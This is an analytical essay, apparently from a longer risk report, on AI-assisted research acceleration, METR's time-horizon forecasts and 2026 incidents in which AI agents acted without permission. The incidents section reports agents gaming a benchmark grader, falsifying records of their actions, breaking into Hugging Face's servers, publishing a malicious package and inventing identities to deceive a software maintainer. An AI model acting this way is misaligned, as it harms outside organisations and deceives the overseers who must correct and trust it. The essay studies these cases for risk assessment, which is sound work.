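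If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have made research roughly 1.7 times as productive. That is far below a tenfold speed-up, but the two figures measure different things. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not directly supply, so researchers' work must speed up by more than overall progress does.

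*My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's report, estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If the same relationship held at higher speeds, AI would have to make engineering about four to six times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a long extrapolation, and AI may now also help with work other than engineering. But it suggests that a modest-looking gain in overall progress could reflect working conditions not very far from METR's tenfold threshold.

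Estimates of how much coding agents increase researchers' output vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is of equal quality, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. In one common model, output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code is one-third, eight times as much code doubles output.

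METR considered the staff's own estimate of a gain of about 12 times very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR's reasons were that people answered with little thought and that a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The most important finding for the first premise is that AI contributed mainly as an assistant. According to Rodriguez, one researcher described colleagues who "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that example, the agents make many low-effort attempts while a person decides what is worth trying and recognises what has worked, so the agents need neither research taste nor a long task horizon.

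Anthropic's own figures from September fit this description fairly well. The company's R&D Automation Index rates work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request, with human oversight. Business Today reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

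If the 26% took people no time and the other 74% took as long as before, people would be only 1.35 times as fast overall. To become twice as fast, they would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. More than half of the gain in speed would then come from AI assistance with work that people still lead, and the true share would be larger because supervising AL4 work takes time. This calculation assumes that the index measures researchers' time, which it may not. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

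### Doubts about METR's estimate

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR, quoted in The Indian Express, says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. In a response reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

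METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it had no financial reason to please the company, though AI developers do give it access to their models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, its team was uncertain and disagreed internally. According to thezvi, the researchers had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

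Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Rodriguez, who describes both views, adds that METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may be right, but his reply can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR. Ord's figure is also within the range that METR considers plausible.

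Economists have questioned the cause of the acceleration more than the acceleration itself. Imas and Garicano emphasise higher spending, which need not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running its own agents. Money spent on agents partly pays for AI labour, so the boundary between "more spending" and "help from AI" is unclear. If Imas and Garicano are right, though, AI probably accounts for well under 80% of the acceleration.

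Rodriguez reports that another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, examined public data because he expected them to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. Public data are relevant because Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies'. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals'. If Anthropic was catching up, its growth was unusually slow before October 2025 or unusually fast afterwards, and neither would be much evidence of what AI assistance does elsewhere.

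The timing of the acceleration only weakly supports METR's explanation of what sustains it now. Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours at a time, but METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so models' judgement may not have improved twice as fast. An index of this kind can also understate progress. Rodriguez recounts METR's point that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even as AI helps to solve famous open problems.

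METR's estimate could be substantially wrong and still weaken the first premise as it applies to AI research. Even at 1.4 times the old rate, with AI responsible for half of the increase, models that can't run a research programme would still bring their successors sooner. The danger in this threat model comes from those successors, which may have the autonomy that current models lack. Current models can contribute to it just by being useful to people who want to build the successors.

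A rogue agent would have much less access to this kind of help. It could hire people for particular jobs without revealing that it was an AI, but it would still have to decide what to ask for, judge what it got back and keep track of the project itself. The premise therefore remains more plausible for rogue replication.

Anthropic used to deny that it had reached its own threshold of two years' progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the company now says it has, in its latest filing for its stock market listing, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. By Anthropic's own account, it reached the threshold while Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area of research the company had measured.

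## What do the incidents of 2026 show about autonomy?

In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company or to work together. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed smaller incidents of their own. In these cases, agents acted for hours or days without anyone's permission, which raises the question of whether anyone could have expected this from their time horizons.

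### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough for several days' work. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. It had switched off safeguards that its public products use in order to measure the models' full ability.

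Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

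The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal service that other agents used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

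Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a grader to read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool that grader. As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the string.

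They organised this project in some detail. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent divided the work into several lines of research. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with the new agent. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left as volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks.

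The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as naming one owner for each file and letting others veto a change. Once, a file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its own copy when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over and held off on making its own changes.

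At other times the coordination was poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as consent. Some agents ignored requests to wait or overwrote one another's work. METR finds it hard to say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. But it thinks the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

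The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the grader. Early on 11 July, one agent got Hugging Face's servers to release internal data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that they needed less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some other private data.

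METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the grader, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them.

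The agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them misread the error message as a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

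### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its infrastructure. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July, nine days after the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

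Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents began leaving one another messages. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop. The agents' heavy use of the shared service crashed it on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were using a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

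The return of the message board matters for the inability argument because it suggests that a single agent's time horizon gives little idea of how long a group of agents like this can keep a project going. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier boards, which may be why agents running it started a new one so quickly. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. No single agent had to stay coherent from May to July, because later agents could pick up where others had stopped.

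METR's account of the agents' teamwork has an important weakness. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that this may have made the attacking agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The extent of the damage does not depend on this analysis, since OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated it separately.

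### What agents did on their own

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner left them connected. The models used only basic techniques. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

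In one run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious package in a public software library that it believed was part of the simulation. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, and when they all failed, it found an email service that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

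This agent recovered from a series of failures, which the simple theory of compounding errors assumes cannot happen. But it could not get enough money to buy a phone number, and an agent trying to survive outside its developer's control would need to pay for much more. Its judgement was also poor. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in failed agent runs, where an early mistake often persisted despite evidence against it.

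The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way to rejecting it, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that tried to deceive people. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

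That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Such handovers therefore happened with models from two companies.

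AISI found no resulting real-world harm. On 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, its security staff noticed unusual network traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI cannot yet say whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

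This incident comes closest to testing stealth and an understanding of opponents, the skills METR had found weak in the spring. The agent attempted both and failed against an alert volunteer. That fits METR's finding, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### A simulated attack on a company network

None of the incidents can be compared directly with a time horizon, because nobody knows how long a person would have needed for the same work. But AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", a controlled test in which an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines.

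AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and that a later version did so twice as often. AISI also reports that the later version was the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. The last column of the table gives the success rate for a 20-hour task on a curve with the same slope as METR's curve for Opus 4.6.

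| Model | Completed attacks | Average steps completed | Success rate that METR's horizon implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 42% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | at least 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | at least 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | no published horizon |

The models did about as well as their horizons would suggest, or slightly worse. The comparison is rough because it rests on a single task whose length AISI estimated. Still, it gives no sign that METR's measurements understate what a single agent can do in a long hacking task.

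The test also shows that a small gain in reliability can matter a lot. Under the simple compounding formula, an agent would need to get 96.3% of the steps right to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of successful attacks.

These networks are easier to attack than most real ones. CyberScoop describes them as small and undefended, so nobody is looking for the intruder or shutting it out. The models that anyone can download and run without a developer's safeguards are also less capable than the leading models. In July 2026, GLM-5.2, the best such model that AISI discusses, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5.

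### Do agents already act coherently for days?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack should change people's minds and, writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". On this reading, agents can already pursue a goal for days if there are many of them and they can check their progress. A group of agents worked on one problem from 8 to 13 July, kept its knowledge when individual agents stopped, and broke into a well-known technology company along the way.

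If that is right, the second premise of the inability argument, that current models fail at most tasks that would take a person days, is a poor guide to what they can do in groups. The third premise, that accumulating errors will probably break a long chain of actions, also looks weaker. The agents made many errors, some of which ended their own runs, but the attack continued because other agents could take over. When one agent found a way in, it posted the method, and hundreds of others could use it.

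However, having many agents helped only against errors that they did not share. Nearly all were copies of one model. They drew the same wrong conclusion from the same paper, and the group never corrected it. The agents could see at once whether they had gained access to a server, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it could not report its score. So they did very well at the part of the project that gave them feedback and wasted most of their effort on the rest. METR and Epoch found the same gap between verifiable tasks and work that requires judgement.

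A more sceptical reading is that these incidents are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. All of them happened in hacking tests, a kind of work that suits the models unusually well. The developers or testers had switched off safeguards, the harm was limited, and people discovered every case. This reading mainly supports the first premise, that a catastrophe would take much more than the agents managed here. On this reading, the second premise could still hold for other kinds of work, such as earning money or winning people's trust.

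The narrow domain is a good reason not to generalise from these incidents. The missing safeguards are a weaker objection, because an argument that models are incapable of dangerous autonomy has to hold without safeguards and should be tested without them. They are still a good reason to expect less trouble from public products, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say that their usual safeguards would have caught or blocked this behaviour.

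The limited harm is also weak evidence that the agents could not have done more, because they were not trying to do damage. METR describes one that had obtained a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using other credentials it had no right to use.

It also doesn't mean much that people discovered the attacks. OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, with small tests of this in at least 96 of the transcripts, but in the cases METR saw they were trying to fool the grader, not the staff. Although they made little effort to hide from people, OpenAI still took nine days to connect them with the break-in. The organisations that Claude entered learned of it only when Anthropic told them. In the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, the chance that people notice a failure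 may therefore be lower than a developer would hope, even for agents that aren't trying to be stealthy.

The best evidence for the sceptical reading is how much the agents depended on OpenAI. They ran on its computers, with budgets it had given them, and most of the attack ended when their runs did. This fits METR's judgement in the spring that agents could start small rogue deployments but not sustain them against resistance. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 of their message stores within hours. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, though OpenAI later found another version of the model in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Neither report contains any sign that the agents managed to resist.

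## How fast does the doubling of horizons shrink the margin?

The best models' time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so a margin that looks large in hours may not last long. If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a threshold *H* after

$$\text{months to threshold} = D \times \log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the threshold. A threshold eight times the current horizon is three doublings away, which takes 9 months if horizons double every 3 months and 21 months if they double every 7. METR's estimates of the doubling time cover almost exactly the range from 3 to 7 months.

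### How long is a doubling?

METR originally found that task horizons doubled about every seven months across models released between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it remeasured 14 models on TH1.1 and published the comparison below. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
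| 2019 to 2025 | original | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | original | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 7 times |
| since 2024 | original | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17 times |

On both suites, growth looks faster when the starting date is later. Progress may really have sped up around 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January update, METR's first report had already suggested a recent doubling time of three to five months, though based on only six models.

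The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. The move to TH1.1 cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same, because it lowered the measured horizons of early models and raised those of recent ones. METR points out that 131 days is within the old estimate's interval, but that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites largely overlap.

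METR's software correction of March 2026 slightly slows the measured growth in horizons because, as METR notes, it lowered recent models' 50% horizons more than earlier ones. Lowering the end of the trend since 2024 by 20%, the largest correction, would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 92, which is too little to matter.

Most commentators, including MIT Technology Review in the account relayed by Newsroom America, now put the doubling time at about four months. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The calculations below use that figure, with 89 days as the fast case and seven months as the slow one.

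### From hours to dates

The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon was about four hours. The table gives the number of months from March 2026 until the best models would reach three longer horizons if the trend continued unchanged.

| Horizon to reach | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
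|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 50% | 1.3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 50% | 3.4 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 50% | 7.0 | 20 | 25 | 49 |
| 40 hours | 80% | 3.3 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 167 hours | 80% | 5.4 | 16 | 19 | 38 |
| 2,000 hours | 80% | 9.0 | 26 | 32 | 63 |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon reaches a working month in about March 2027 and a working year in about April 2028. At 7 months per doubling, it reaches them in about March 2028 and April 2030. The 80% horizon is two doublings behind, so it reaches each length about 7 months later at the faster rate and 14 months later at the slower one.

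The 80% rows assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Even Witkin agrees that the two have improved at similar rates. But neither trend is independent evidence for the other, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve.

If the trend has held, the best models passed a 50% horizon of 40 hours some time before the end of 2026. The three rates give horizons of about 115, 80 and 36 hours by late November. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the strongest available models near the bottom of that range, at 30 to 40 hours. This is a weak check because Todd inferred the estimate from Anthropic's internal capability index, not from timed tasks.

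An evaluator can't use the whole margin, because a twofold or threefold gap between a model's horizon and a threshold is within the measurement error. Suppose a threat model requires a horizon of a working month, and the evaluator stops relying on the inability argument once the best measured horizon is within a factor of three of that. From March 2026, the best horizon would need 1.8 doublings to reach this cutoff. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, it reached the cutoff in about October 2026. If each takes seven months, it will do so in about April 2027.

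Growth also limits how long an assessment stays valid. In six months, horizons grow 4.2 times at the fastest of the three rates and 1.8 times at the slowest. In its November 2025 assessment, METR allowed for growth of about seven times in that period, enough to cover a doubling time as short as two months. The same allowance applied to a 16-hour horizon would give a ceiling of almost 120 hours. METR argued that a 20-hour horizon was too short to be dangerous, but it would need a different argument for 120 hours.

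These dates are for the leading models, which their developers can monitor. Models that anyone can download follow later. In AISI's simulated network attack, the best such model of July 2026 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier. If that lag is typical, downloadable models reach each horizon about eight months after the leading models, and no developer can switch them off.

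### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

A tenfold error in the current horizon is only 3.3 doublings, so it moves every date in the table by 12 months at the middle rate and 23 months at the slowest. Some disputes over METR's numbers are about this large. Restating the horizons in an insider's hours instead of a newcomer's (a factor of 5 to 18) would delay the dates by 8 to 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, which would shift the last three rows by a year.

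Kwa's defence, that the rate matters more than the level, is right for distant thresholds, because an error in the rate accumulates over many doublings. If the doubling time is seven months rather than 3.6, models reach a horizon of a working year two years later, which is twice the delay caused by the tenfold error in the level. They reach a horizon of a working week about four and a half months later, a far shorter delay than the tenfold error causes. Judging whether models will be dangerous in the next six months therefore depends on getting the level right.

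### How steady is the trend?

The doubling time has changed little when people have reanalysed METR's data. ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10%, which would shift the working-year date by only two or three months. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* adds that many curves besides METR's logistic one give the same exponential growth. But all these checks use the same tasks and models, so they can show that METR described the past correctly but are weak evidence about the next two years.

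*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the TH1.1 data. The models describe the data about equally well, with almost identical scores for the accuracy of their probabilities, but their forecasts differ greatly.

A small, steady change in the doubling time is enough to cause such a disagreement. Suppose the first doubling after March 2026 takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month after 11 months and a working year after 19. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes 14 and 34 months. The gap between the two paths grows from three months at the first threshold to more than a year at the second.

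Noise makes it harder to tell which path the models are on. Lee notes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.6 and could be a statistical artefact. METR's 95% interval for that model spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

A different worry concerns METR's assumption that equal multiples of human time are equally hard, which Nguyen and Fithian dropped. In a simplified version of their model,

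$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *a* is the ability of the AI model, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to bend, required it never to fall, and used the same *f* for all 26 AI models in the data. They tested the fit by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out, and their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 scores they calculated. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because *f* is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes.

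They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method never uses the models' release dates. To their surprise, the abilities they estimated were almost identical to METR's published horizons once put on the same scale. The steady line on METR's graph therefore seems to reflect steady growth in ability, and the doubt is about how to convert that ability into hours.

How fast the margin shrinks depends on the shape of *f* beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks. If ability keeps rising at a constant rate, horizons double regularly only where *f* is straight. A two-month project might be little harder than a two-week one because it contains more of the same kind of work. In that case *f* would be flat, and a model's horizon could rise from two weeks to two months almost at once. Long projects might instead depend much more on early decisions that nobody can check for weeks, and then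 the horizon could stall while ability continued to grow.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, takes the objection further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, as degrees Celsius do for heat. A small step in a benchmark score can therefore be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI in general is improving exponentially, or has stopped improving. It weakens the margin formula less, because the formula doesn't need each doubling to be an equal gain. A threat model's requirement, like a horizon, is a length of human time, so the formula needs only the doublings to keep arriving at a predictable pace.

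The pace may also depend on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check. The short doubling times may therefore apply to hacking and research engineering but not to avoiding investigators, the long task that a rogue agent most needs to do well.

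### The rate in real work

OpenAI's internal records allow a rough check on the trend outside METR's tests. The October success rates for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours implied a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. Drawing the same kind of curve through the March rates that OpenAI gives, 23% and 13%, shows how fast the horizon grew:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
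|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | about 2 h 15 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at a rate between METR's recent and long-run trends, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's claim of slow growth at 80%. The 80% horizon grew slowly here because the curve flattened. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than the shorter ones, so the line through the two points suggests little gain on tasks of a few minutes.

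But OpenAI's two figures do not cover tasks of a few minutes, so the result depends on extrapolating to them. If we assume the curve has the same slope in both months, as the best-performing method in Barry's analysis did, both horizons double every 3.5 months. Two groups of tasks are not enough to tell whether reliability is doubling three times a year or once every year and a half, especially as the mix of tasks may have changed.

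Naam observes that even a hundredfold gap between forecasts and real work is only about seven doublings. Real work would catch up in two years if each doubling took 3.6 months, but it would take more than ten years if each took 19 months. The gap Naam documents is therefore only modestly reassuring by itself. Most of the reassurance in his essay comes from the slower growth, for which there is less evidence.

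### What could change the rate

AI-assisted research is the main reason to expect faster growth. Rodriguez argues that if a company hands its models a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work and speeds up the development of the one after it. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, roughly the period in which horizons doubled every three to four months. If horizons now double in half that time, about every 1.8 months, a model would reach a horizon of one working year about 13 months after March 2026, in the spring of 2027.

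That calculation probably overestimates the pace. Anthropic's capability index is a different measure from the time horizon, and the company may partly have been catching up with its rivals. METR has published no reliable horizon since Mythos Preview's that could confirm such a rapid pace. Adding the effect of AI assistance to the trend since 2024 could also count some of that effect twice, because the newest models in the trend may already have been developed with such help.

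Even people who have seen the private evidence are unsure whether the loop will keep getting stronger. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. thezvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge what METR examined or how hard it looked.

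Computing power is the most obvious limit. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies will no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning so quickly. While this training used a small part of a company's computing budget, the company could increase it quickly by moving resources from elsewhere. If it takes 2% of the budget, the company can multiply it by 25 and still have half the budget left. Once it takes half, using the whole budget would only double it, and after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

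A company that runs agents as research assistants also has less computing power left to train their successors. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at public prices, up 62% from September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day, about double the September figure. Another year of 62% monthly growth would multiply the median more than 300 times, which no budget could support. Researchers evidently think the agents are worth the expense, since the median answer in a survey was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months.

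Pauses would also lengthen the doubling time, as thezvi notes, whether companies agree to them or governments impose them. A complete six-month halt would move every date the formula gives by six months. If companies paused only releases, the published trend would appear to slow while their internal models kept improving. Those are the models that matter for sabotage and automated research, so an evaluator who saw only public models could mistake delayed releases for a larger margin.

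### Forecasts

Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend in early 2026 soon had to revise their forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the best 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she guessed higher because growth might have sped up. Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by 5 March she considered her forecast much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would reach about 90 hours by the end of December.

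METR's report on Anthropic prompted another round of revisions in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, with AI systems improving their successors at a rapidly increasing rate. His group assumes that an automated coder needs a horizon of a working year. To reach that from 16 hours by the end of 2027, the 50% horizon would have to double every 3.1 months, close to METR's trend since 2024. The 80% horizon would have to double every 2.4 months, faster than in any row of METR's table.

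The forecast requires the fastest published trend to continue for almost two years, through a range of task lengths where METR has little data. No sudden break in the trend is needed, at least for the 50% time horizon. Feedback from AI-assisted research could make up for some slowing elsewhere, which is presumably why a report about research speed changed so many people's minds even though no new time horizon had appeared.

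Others expect it to take longer. Thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project and thinks an AI system that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Unless someone slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, written at the start of 2026, said the current growth rate suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, even though it expected that rate to fall.

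Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, is at the early extreme. He told an audience in November that a disaster killing very large numbers of people could reasonably happen within six months. At the middle rate, horizons would grow only about threefold in that time. A catastrophe that soon would therefore require either that companies' internal models are already within a few multiples of the dangerous level, or that progress is about to get much faster than any trend METR has measured.

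Mother Jones describes this as an outlier. Even the people who worry most about AI takeover usually think such risks are a few years away and not inevitable, and many outside that small community reject the premises. The dispute is partly about how long a horizon would be dangerous, which can't be determined from the doubling time. Two people could agree on every number in METR's table and still expect very different things of 2027 if one thinks a horizon of a few hundred hours is enough for disaster and the other thinks even 2,000 hours would leave people in control.
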